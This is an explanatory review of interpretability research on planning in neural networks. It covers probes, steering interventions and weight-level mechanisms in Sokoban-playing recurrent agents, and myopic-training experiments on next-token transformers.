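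Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore use the *macro F1* score. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right (precision, P) with the share of true cases that it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro score is the plain average over the five labels, so rare directions count as much as "never". Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues publish for each label gives these results:

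| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is almost bound to fail, since its only input is what is currently on that square. The nine-square baseline is a fairer comparison, and probes on the agent's activations still score more than 0.4 higher. Reading more squares helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the agent, which suggests that the agent stores each square's label mostly at that square.

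An untrained copy of the network, like the one Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, would have been a useful further control, because even random convolutions mix information from neighbouring squares. However, the probe scores rise during early training, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

The labels don't record when anything will happen. To check whether the agent also represents the timing of its actions, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes took an entire layer as input and had 10,240 parameters, they did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. They conclude that the agent doesn't plan by writing down a list of actions in order. The result also shows that their method can reject a hypothesis about how an agent plans.

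### How a route takes shape

The researchers can draw the predictions for every square as arrows on the board and watch them change from tick to tick. The arrows usually form connected routes, many of which lead from a box to a target. Some grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, until the two parts meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, which is efficient when both the start and the goal are known. It suits Sokoban well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The agent can also extend several routes in the same tick.

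In one example, the first tick produces a short route for a box through a corridor to the nearest target. The route can't work because once the box is in the corridor, the agent can't get past it to push it round the bend, or to reach another box and target on the other side. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. In another example, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can't reach any other target, and after a few ticks the arrows lead the other box elsewhere.

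Bush and colleagues also changed the game in ways that the agent had never met in training:

- **No agent on the board.** The network still formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, it lost them again after many steps, which Bush and colleagues can't explain.
- **Five or six boxes.** The routes still connected boxes to targets.
- **A new wall across a planned route.** In all five published examples, the network replaced the blocked route with another.
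- **A wall that disappears and opens a shorter route.** The network switched to the shorter route in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

The arrows also contain mistakes, more often in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first determines where the boxes should go and then how the agent gets there. They regard most of the mistakes as intermediate stages, because later steps almost always correct them.

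All of this evidence comes from a small number of levels that the researchers built to make the routes easy to see, with five examples of each pattern. The examples show that the network can drop a route that doesn't work, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the probes predicted what the agent went on to do with steadily increasing accuracy. They interpret this as the plan improving. It could partly reflect the network settling on a decision, good or bad, since the score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour. But the agent also solves more levels after standing still, so at least some of the changes must be improvements.

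### Longer corridors need more time

If the agent builds its routes step by step, it should need more time for longer routes. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels that have one target at the entrance to a corridor and a second box and target at its far end. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto the first target. This push earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. To solve the level, the agent has to push the box out of the way instead.

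There were 80 levels for each corridor length. The number of steps that the agent had to stand still before it could solve at least half of them rose with the length:

| Corridor length | Steps standing still |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives a length of 4 for the second row, apparently by mistake, since the levels have corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares.) The agent needs about one more step, or three ticks, for every four extra squares of corridor. This is slower than the nine squares per step that the architecture allows, so the speed at which information can travel through the network doesn't fully explain the limit.

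The arrows suggest that the agent revises its plan in the meantime. In the longest corridors, its planned path after three ticks leads straight into the nearby box, which would push the box onto the target. Over the following steps, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this path reaches the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changes, and the agent pushes the box aside.

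This is better evidence than the individual examples, because Bush and colleagues could predict the effect of corridor length from their account of how the agent plans. A fixed set of rules about the squares around the agent shouldn't need more time for a longer corridor. However, the result doesn't show that the agent compares several complete solutions. Extending one path backwards until it meets an obstacle to the current plan would produce the same delay.

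### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probes' vectors for particular labels to the memory of chosen squares. They tried this in two kinds of specially built levels. Each level has a short and a long solution, and the agent normally takes the short one.

In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers add the vector for "never" to the squares of the short path at every step. They also add a vector for a direction to the first square of the long path until the agent steps there. *Box-Shortcut* levels work the same way, but the two paths are for a box, and the researchers use the vectors for box pushes. Each kind has 25 designs, which the researchers rotate and reflect to make 200 levels.

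An intervention counts as a success only if the agent goes on to solve the level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
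| Box-Shortcut | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly work better. The agent has to solve the whole level, so the interventions can't succeed merely by spoiling its play. They also mark only the first square of the long route, so the agent has to work out the rest. When the plan was read again after four steps, its arrows also followed the long route.

In Agent-Shortcut levels, though, the random vectors succeed surprisingly often, about 30% of the time. The standard deviation across the five sets of vectors is more than 30 percentage points, so some sets must have worked much more often than others. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can sometimes steer the agent away from it. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors, is therefore the most convincing in the table, even though the Agent-Shortcut figures are higher.

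When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only directions, the intervention succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's own path than for box routes. The high success rates in Agent-Shortcut levels therefore depend heavily on making the short path look closed. Vector strength also mattered, because weak vectors changed too little and very strong ones disrupted the network.

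A third experiment tried to make the agent play better. It used 200 levels, similar to the corridor levels, that the agent solves only if it first stands still. The researchers tried marking the target at the corridor entrance as a square that the agent would cross on its way in, and separately tried marking the nearby box as one that the agent would push out of the way. Each change let the agent solve levels that it would otherwise fail, without any extra time.

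The first of these changes is especially informative because it adds only a future step of the agent and doesn't touch the box, yet the agent then decides to push the box somewhere else. In layer 2, marking the agent's path works very well, while marking the box works no better than random vectors. In layer 3, marking the box works much better than marking the path. From this difference, Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, but the experiment doesn't show which computation detects them.

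### Plans and the benefit of extra time appear together

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from extra time, the plans and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only after standing still for five steps. The copies with the best probe scores also solved the most additional levels after standing still.

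This correlation is weak evidence because many abilities improve in early training. More relevantly, the copies that solved more levels with extra time were also those whose plans became more accurate during that time. But all these copies come from one training run, so both measures could rise together for some other reason. The interventions in the corridor levels are better evidence that the plans contribute to the benefit, because the researchers changed the plan and got the effect of extra time.

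*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training in another DRC(3,3) agent. As the agent improved, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because a better agent already solves most medium levels without extra time.

### Other agents

The DRC architecture suits Sokoban unusually well because it has a memory for every square and updates that memory several times before each action. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on agents that lack some of these features.

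A DRC(9,1) agent, with nine layers and one tick per action, solved 94.2% of unseen levels after 100 million steps of training. With extra time, it solved another 5.3% of medium levels. Probes found the agent's path in its last two layers and the box routes in layers 6 to 8. The probes for box routes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but changing the routes worked much better in layer 6. The layer where a plan is easier to read is therefore not always the better place to change it.

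A DRC(1,9) agent has one layer and nine ticks per action. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained just 0.8% on medium levels from extra time, yet the probes and interventions worked on it too. Such plans don't require several layers or several ticks per action.

The ResNet agent is the closest to Leela, because it has no memory and chooses each action in a single pass. Across its 24 blocks of layers, the probes for box routes were most accurate around block 10 and those for the agent's path around block 16, which fits the idea that the network computes the box routes first. In two of four example levels, the arrows formed a working plan by block 10. In slides about this work, Bush and colleagues call the evidence from the ResNet preliminary. If it is confirmed, a network can refine a plan from layer to layer within one pass, as Leela would have to. But the ResNet learned from the same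 long-term rewards as the DRC agents, so the evidence doesn't show that a one-step target would produce such plans.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, where it collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. According to the slides, there is evidence that the agent plans differently in this game, planning only forwards and a varying distance ahead. This is plausible, since the maze has no fixed end point to work back from. But both games take place on a grid, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

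### How well the agent meets the three conditions

The agent clearly acts on what the probes detect. The interventions change its route in the predicted direction, usually much more reliably than random vectors do, and they also improve its play in the corridor levels.

It also *forms plans*, though not quite in the original sense, which requires sequences of future actions. In the nine-square example, the labels determine the order of the moves because there is only one path. With four boxes, the labels show where each box will go but not which one the agent will move first, and in Sokoban the wrong order can make a level unsolvable. The agent may store the order in a form that nobody has looked for, or it may decide the order only as it goes along.

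The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of the examples in which a bad route disappears, and Bush and colleagues don't count how often this happens or how often the agent follows a bad route. Both would be fairly easy to count, because a search program could check every decoded route in thousands of ordinary levels.

The corridor levels help fill this gap, because in them the agent gives up a push that earns an immediate reward once its path needs the same square. This can reasonably count as predicting a consequence, since the definition allows any method of prediction. But the network could do this by checking whether two routes conflict, without judging how good either plan is overall. The evidence supports this modest kind of evaluation better than it supports a comparison of complete plans.

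The probes also limit what Bush and colleagues could observe, because they chose both concepts in advance and each probe assigns just one of five labels to a square. If the network gives some routes more weight than others, or gradually weakens a route before dropping it, the arrows won't show much of that process. The clearest evidence of evaluation would be a mechanism in the weights that removes bad routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes one in another DRC(3,3) agent, where negative values at an obstacle spread back along a route and erase its last steps.

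## The Sokoban planning mechanism, traced through channels and weights

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in California, trained and released the network in which negative values spread back from an obstacle. It is a DRC(3,3) agent trained for two billion steps. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) examines what the agent does with extra time. (A later version drops "behavior" from the title and lists Taufeeque first.) *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then works out much of the planning mechanism from the weights. It was published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. This kind of work is feasible because the agent has only 1.29 million parameters, about 85 times fewer than Leela's T82.

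### Six extra steps

The agent solves 99.3% of unseen ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave it more time by showing it the opening position several times before letting it act. With six of these *thinking steps*, it solved 81.3% of the 50,000 medium levels. Adding more steps, up to 16, did not improve the result further.

With six thinking steps, the agent solved some levels that it had failed before (6.9% of all levels) and failed some that it had solved (2.2%), which gives the net gain of 4.7 percentage points. It solved another 24% of all levels either way but with a different return, which was higher on 19% and lower on 5%.

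On the levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it put the first three boxes on their targets later, and the last box earlier, than it did without that time. This suggests that without extra time it places easy boxes too soon and obstructs the remaining ones. In one level, without extra time, it immediately pushes a box one square to the right, and by the time it has dealt with another box, a third can no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level.

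Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed the shortest solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and found only a weak relation between the thinking steps a level needs and the number of positions A\* examines. They suggest that the network relies on different heuristics. The weak relation would also fit a network that spends its time extending routes rather than examining many positions one after another.

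### Pacing before the first push

The agent often takes extra time on its own by walking in a circle, back to where it started, without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. These cycles look wasteful because the agent loses 0.1 points with every step.

The agent may pace in cycles to get time to plan, and most tests of this idea support it. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When individual cycles were replaced with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made exactly the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length, in at least 60% of levels. This suggests that the agent usually needs only the computation that happens while it paces.

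The quality of the plan supports the same conclusion. On hard levels, a probe for the boxes' future directions had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes without one. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The faster rise is weaker evidence, since a bad plan has more room to improve.

In another test, the researchers retrained the agent with an extra action, standing still, which cost between 0.05 and 0.1 points while a move still cost 0.1. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agents did so, while the total number of steps they spent on pacing or standing still hardly changed. Training therefore seems to maintain a certain amount of delay and to favour the cheapest way of getting it. (The share of levels solved ranged from 60% to 70% across these agents. The researchers call this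 similar, which is generous.)

Pacing increases the agent's expected return only if the agent does it mainly on levels it would otherwise be likely to fail. Six steps of pacing incur about 0.56 points in penalties, and with a discount factor of 0.97 the delay also shrinks all later rewards by 17%. If solving a level is worth 4 points at the start and failing it is worth −2 (invented figures), pacing loses about 1.2 points on a level that the agent would have solved anyway. Raising the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points gains only 0.28 points.

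This doesn't require the network to decide to stall. A probe trained to detect whether the agent is currently in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes". Perhaps the agent walks around until some plan is strong enough to make it push a box, and training has kept this habit because it helps. This fits the observation that once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it goes in circles until time runs out, even though extra time is then useless.

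### Boards larger than those in training

The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer wall. Its ConvLSTM layers apply the same weights to every square, so they can process a board of any size, but the final part of the network, which picks an action, accepts only the original size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced this part, which has about 0.8 million parameters, with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action from the third layer. The probe chose the same action as the original part 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

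They then tried the network on puzzles from a public collection:

| Board | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The agent solved a low share of levels even on boards of the familiar size, so these puzzles are hard for it for reasons other than size. The cruder output probably also makes it fail some levels. Still, the largest board it solved measured 14×27, nearly four times the area of its training boards. It needed 128 thinking steps to solve one large level. Extra thinking steps could also hurt. The agent solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

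In a simpler test, the researchers built levels in which the agent has to move boxes through a long zigzag of corridors. It solved every such level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 on, however long it had to think. This is odd because the network builds a route by repeating one local step, so more repetitions should extend the route. The researchers later found the explanation in the network's weights.

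### A map of the board for every direction

Taking the same one of a layer's 32 numbers, say the thirteenth, from every square gives a map of the whole board, or *channel*. Three layers give 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and sorted them by what makes them active:

| Group | Channels | A high value on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will go in the channel's direction |
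| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several of the above together |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move is in the channel's direction |
| Objects | 8 | There is a target here, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the *path channels*. They hold much the same information as the box and agent labels that Bush and colleagues read with probes, but here a single channel often has a clear meaning by itself and can be read without a trained classifier.

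Some path channels represent moves in roughly the next 10 steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes cross the same square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. At first, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" only in a long-term one, because the short-term "right" suppresses the short-term "down". After the first push, the suppression stops and "down" moves into the short-term channel. The two kinds of channel store part of the plan's order, which the probes for direction alone could not show. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also report that another probe accurately predicts which box the agent will push next.

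To turn the plan into an action, the network copies the boxes' paths into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent pushes from behind the box. The agent-movement channels also extend paths from the agent to the boxes. Another group of channels picks out the move on the agent's current square, and a further group spreads it over the whole board, where the output layers read it.

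### How the weights build and remove a path

The weights between two channels form a *kernel*, a small table of 3×3 numbers. It determines how much each square's value in one channel depends on the values in and around that square in the other. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues identify kernels for each part of the process:

1. **Starting.** The encoder's weights detect the boxes, the agent and the targets and activate short pieces of path next to them. A piece at a box leads away from it, and a piece at a target leads towards it.
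2. **Extending.** Other kernels pass activation from a square to the next one in the same direction. One set works forwards from the boxes, another backwards from the targets.
3. **Turning.** A separate kernel passes activation to a channel for a different direction. Its weights are smaller, so the network prefers to go straight on and turns mostly where the straight path ends.
4. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that cancel the activation which would otherwise spill over onto them.
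5. **Choosing.** On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so that a small lead grows until only one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *winner-takes-all*.
6. **Withdrawing.** When a path runs into an obstacle, the negative value there spreads back along the path through the same kernels that extended it. The last steps of the path fade, and a suppressed alternative can take over.

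After each action, the encoder also uses the new image of the board to remove the move the agent has just made. It detects the agent and the boxes in their new positions and adds values of the opposite sign there.

### One board through five updates

A small invented board shows how these parts work together. The agent (A) stands to the left of a box (B), and the target (T) is at the bottom of a corridor. Walls are marked #, and everything outside the drawing is also wall.

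```
      1  2  3  4
  a   #  .  .  #
  b   A  B  .  .
  c   #  #  .  #
  d   #  #  .  #
  e   #  #  .  #
  f   #  #  .  #
  g   #  #  T  #
```

The agent has to push the box right once to b3, then walk around through a2 and a3 and push it down five times. If it pushes the box right twice, the box gets stuck on b4.

In this simplified version, there are only two channels, "box right" and "box down". A path keeps 90% of its strength when it goes straight on to the next square and 40% when it turns. The stronger direction on a square sets the weaker one to zero. A move into a wall gets the value −1, of which 90% passes back to the square before it. The strengths then develop like this:

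| Update | Right at b3 | Right at b4 | Down at b3 | Newest square on the path from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f3 (1.00) |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | e3 (0.90) |
| 3 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0 | d3 (0.81) |
| 4 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.40 | c3 (0.73) |
| 5 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.06 | b3 |

At update 1, "right" also becomes active on the box's own square, b2, with strength 1. At update 2, this path reaches b3, where "right" (0.90) suppresses "down" (0.40). At update 3, the path reaches b4, from which a push to the right would run into the wall. The negative value reaches b3 at update 4 and cancels "right" there (0.90 − 0.90 = 0), so "down" is no longer suppressed. At update 5, the path growing upwards from the target arrives and adds 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 to "down", and the plan now leads from the box to the target.

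The real network has several channels for each direction in each of its three layers, its first pieces of path can cover several squares, and its values pass through functions that keep them within limits. But the example still shows why the network doesn't need a central program to detect the dead end. The same local step that built the path also carries the effect of the wall to the turning point.

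### Testing the channels and kernels

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed channels during play and counted how often the agent took the different action that they had chosen for it. They used 10,000 moments from standard levels, which makes this a broader test than the specially built levels of Bush and colleagues:

| What they changed | Agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
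| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using earlier probes | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using earlier probes | 20.7% |

The next-action channels sit just before the output, so their almost perfect scores are not evidence of planning. The 86.3% score for box movement is more informative. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't restrict the measurement to those moments.

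The researchers also tested whether the path channels carry the network's plan from one step to the next. They replaced the contents of a group of channels with what those channels would have contained if the network had started from a blank state one step earlier. This erases anything the network worked out before then but leaves its short-term computation intact. On medium levels, the share solved fell by 57.6% when they replaced the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they replaced the other 37. Because there are more path channels, they also tried replacing a random 37 of them, and the share solved still fell by 41.3%.

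In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both are active at first, and within a few steps one suppresses the other. When the researchers set the kernel weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. On the small board above, the same change would leave both directions active at b3.

To study how the network withdraws a path, the researchers built a 20×20 level where the path from the target first goes straight up, turns, and hits a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, the path fades as far as an earlier junction, and the other branch grows from there until it connects with the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it straight through the wall.

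They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength right after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, for example when directions compete. That is plausible, but until someone separates these cases, the evidence for withdrawal is much better for distant moves than for imminent ones. Because the test selects moments when a path is already fading, it also doesn't measure how often the network fails to withdraw a path that it should.

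### Comparison with bidirectional search

A textbook bidirectional search for Sokoban would store complete positions, each with the places of the agent and all four boxes. It would generate new positions forwards from the start and backwards from the solution until some position turned up on both sides. The network has a counterpart to most parts of this procedure, but not to the positions themselves:

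| | Textbook search | The network |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Complete positions | A strength for each direction on each square |
| How it takes a step | Applies the rules to a position | Kernels pass activation to the next square |
| What it extends next | The most promising position in a queue | All paths at once, preferably straight on |
| How it chooses | Compares the costs or values of alternatives | The strongest direction on a square suppresses the others |
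| What happens at a dead end | It drops the branch and takes the next in the queue | Negative values weaken the path from its end |

The match is closest for the *transition rule*, which determines what follows from a move. The kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stopping signals keep paths out of walls. The weights contain this knowledge although nobody gave the network a model of the game. It is only a partial model, since it describes how one object moves and not the resulting board.

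The lack of a complete position matters because boxes can block each other. The network extends each box's path largely independently of the others, and the path channels don't record where the other boxes will be as the plan unfolds. The network often handles these conflicts anyway. In the corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, another DRC agent changed its plan for a box when the agent itself needed to pass through the same square. But Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a level in which the agent endlessly alternates between two boxes, removing one from a target to put the other there. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic failure of planning programs that pursue several goals separately, and say that it happens rarely.

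The comparison is weakest for the *value function*, the part of a search that estimates how good a position or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strengths in the path channels serve as one, because they collect positive and negative information along a path and determine which path survives. But one of their own experiments shows that the strengths have little to do with reward. They gave the network two half-finished paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to go. Every step lowers the score, so the short path is better, but the network chose the long one. When the long path had three squares to go and the short one had two, it chose the short one.

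So the network favours the path that connects first, with straight stretches arriving more strongly. This is normally the shortest path, because all paths grow at about the same speed. The rule works well for Sokoban, but it doesn't estimate the value of each path. The network estimates its return elsewhere, for use in training, and a probe on the whole board reads that estimate almost perfectly. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues examined the same kind of probe square by square and found no sign of separate values for separate plans. They think the network probably counts the squares that the agent will step on.

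The researchers also seem to have become more cautious about calling this a value function. The 2025 preprint has "value function" in its title. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The abstract that Taufeeque and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't mention a value function and calls the algorithm "planning-like". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, the withdrawal of blocked paths is the more important finding, because it shows the network removing part of a plan in response to a predicted consequence, a box against a wall.

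### What the weights explain and what they leave open

Probes can show that a plan exists and changes, but the weights show what causes the changes. Because the weights are the same for every board, they can also explain failures on boards that nobody had in mind when training the network. The zigzag levels are the best example. On large boards, Taufeeque and colleagues saw a path lose strength with every square until it faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Extra thinking time doesn't help, because there is no signal left to extend. Training on 10×10 boards never required the kernels to carry a path further.

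Based on this diagnosis, the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, and the level with the blocked path up to 40×40, where it had failed at 30×30 before. With a factor of 1.4, the network's path on the 40×40 board formed a loop that the network could not withdraw. Multiplying other sets of weights, or all of them, worked less well. The success of such a specific change is strong evidence for the account of how paths grow, and the results also show that extension and withdrawal have to be finely balanced.

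The plan mostly passes from update to update through the layers' outputs rather than through the ConvLSTM's memory. When the researchers replaced this memory with its average at the start of each step, the share of levels solved fell by only 21%. It fell by less than 3% when they did the same to the gate that preserves old memory.

Other agents seem to learn the same mechanism. Four agents trained from different random starting weights also developed short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the main network, this competition appeared after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. The change looks very abrupt in the published graph because the measure jumps to its maximum as soon as a direction supports itself and inhibits the others, however weakly. The weights kept growing long afterwards.

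The account is incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label, and the researchers say that some of these matter at times, apparently on harder levels. The labels also don't fully describe the other channels. When the researchers predicted the channels' values from the visible board and the future moves, the correlation was 66% for the box-movement channels and 51% for the agent-movement channels. With the visible board alone, it stayed below 20%. They regard the 66% and 51% figures as lower bounds, because such a simple prediction leaves out rejected paths and gradual changes.

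Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. To save steps, it sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, but nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away instead of spreading in every direction. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

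It is also unclear how much the mechanism depends on the architecture. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory. A probe that read all its layers predicted the boxes' directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as in the DRC agent, and the plan improved from the early to the middle layers. But no one has traced the ResNet's weights to see whether it extends and withdraws paths in the same way. Transformers may differ more, since attention can connect distant squares directly instead of passing a path from neighbour to neighbour.

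## Transformers trained to predict the next token

Language models are transformers, like Leela's network, and developers first train them on something close to a one-step target. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that follows. If a couplet in the training data ends with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the model has a separate loss for each token from "His" to "rabbit".

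During training, the model always reads the true text, whatever it predicted, a method called *teacher forcing*. A wrong guess for "hunger" doesn't carry over into the rest of the line, because the next prediction still starts from the correct word. The training horizon of an output is therefore a single token, as short as the horizon of a move in Leela's policy training.

### How an error at one word changes the work done at earlier words

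The activations that produce an output also affect later predictions. When the model predicts "rabbit", its attention heads read the activations at all earlier tokens, including the end of the first line. If those activations contain something useful, such as the sound the line must rhyme with, the loss for "rabbit" is lower. Training backpropagates this loss to the earlier positions and adjusts the weights so that those positions supply more useful information. Training also does this for the Sokoban agents, but not for Leela.

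Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects mathematically. They imagine that the model has its own copy of the weights, θ_i, at each position i. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j, the training signal is the sum

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, while those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues call the j > i terms *off-diagonal*, because they lie off the diagonal in a table with a row for each position and a column for each loss. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but in a model with 410 million parameters, the diagonal terms had the larger combined gradient throughout training.

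The next-token loss is therefore one-step for the model's outputs but not for its internal computation.

### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving useful traces

Activations at one position can help at a later one even if the model does little work for the sake of later tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is irrelevant to the present prediction because it will probably be useful later. For example, it might look for rhymes at the end of the first line, where the next token is only a line break. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs for the present prediction, and this also happens to help later. For example, working out at "carrot" that the text is about food may help predict both the next word and, later, "rabbit".

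To measure pre-caching, the researchers trained *myopic* models without the off-diagonal terms. A myopic model still reads its earlier activations, but training treats them as fixed, so the error at "rabbit" no longer changes what the model computes at "carrot". Anything useful it finds at earlier positions must be breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one.

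They first built a task in which pre-caching should pay. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. When the switch is 0, the right output is simply x_n. When it is 1, the right output is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

A two-layer transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once in its last layer. But it can compute sin(10x_n) at every position in the first layer, even though this doesn't help with the current output, and add up the stored values later when the switch requires their sum. Ordinary training produced this solution. A linear probe found sin(10x_n) after the first layer, and the probe couldn't have computed it from x_n because the two have almost no linear relation.

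With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss (divided by p) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. With p = 0.01, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being used, but the ordinary model computed it anyway and reached a loss of 0.096. The off-diagonal terms can evidently train a network to prepare for rare events.

Ordinary text gave a much smaller effect. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on texts of 64 tokens:

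| Training | What the model can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Breadcrumbs and pre-cached information | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Breadcrumbs only | 3.40 |
| Without access to earlier positions | Nothing | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gives the right token about 11% less probability in the geometric mean, but it keeps 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. In another test, a new model read the activations of a frozen ordinary model and was trained only on present predictions. Its loss was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model loses very little present accuracy by helping to predict later tokens. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of the results.

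In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. This evidence is weaker because the researchers continued training finished models, with or without the off-diagonal terms, instead of training new ones from scratch. The gap therefore partly measures how much a short period of myopic training disrupts a model that already pre-caches. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how much a model can gain by preparing for later tokens.

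Pre-caching alone is not look-ahead. The stored sine helps with a later output but does not affect the current one, whereas Leela's representation of a later move affects the move it plays now. To find look-ahead in a next-token predictor, researchers need a task in which the correct next token depends on what comes later.

### Working back from the goal of a maze

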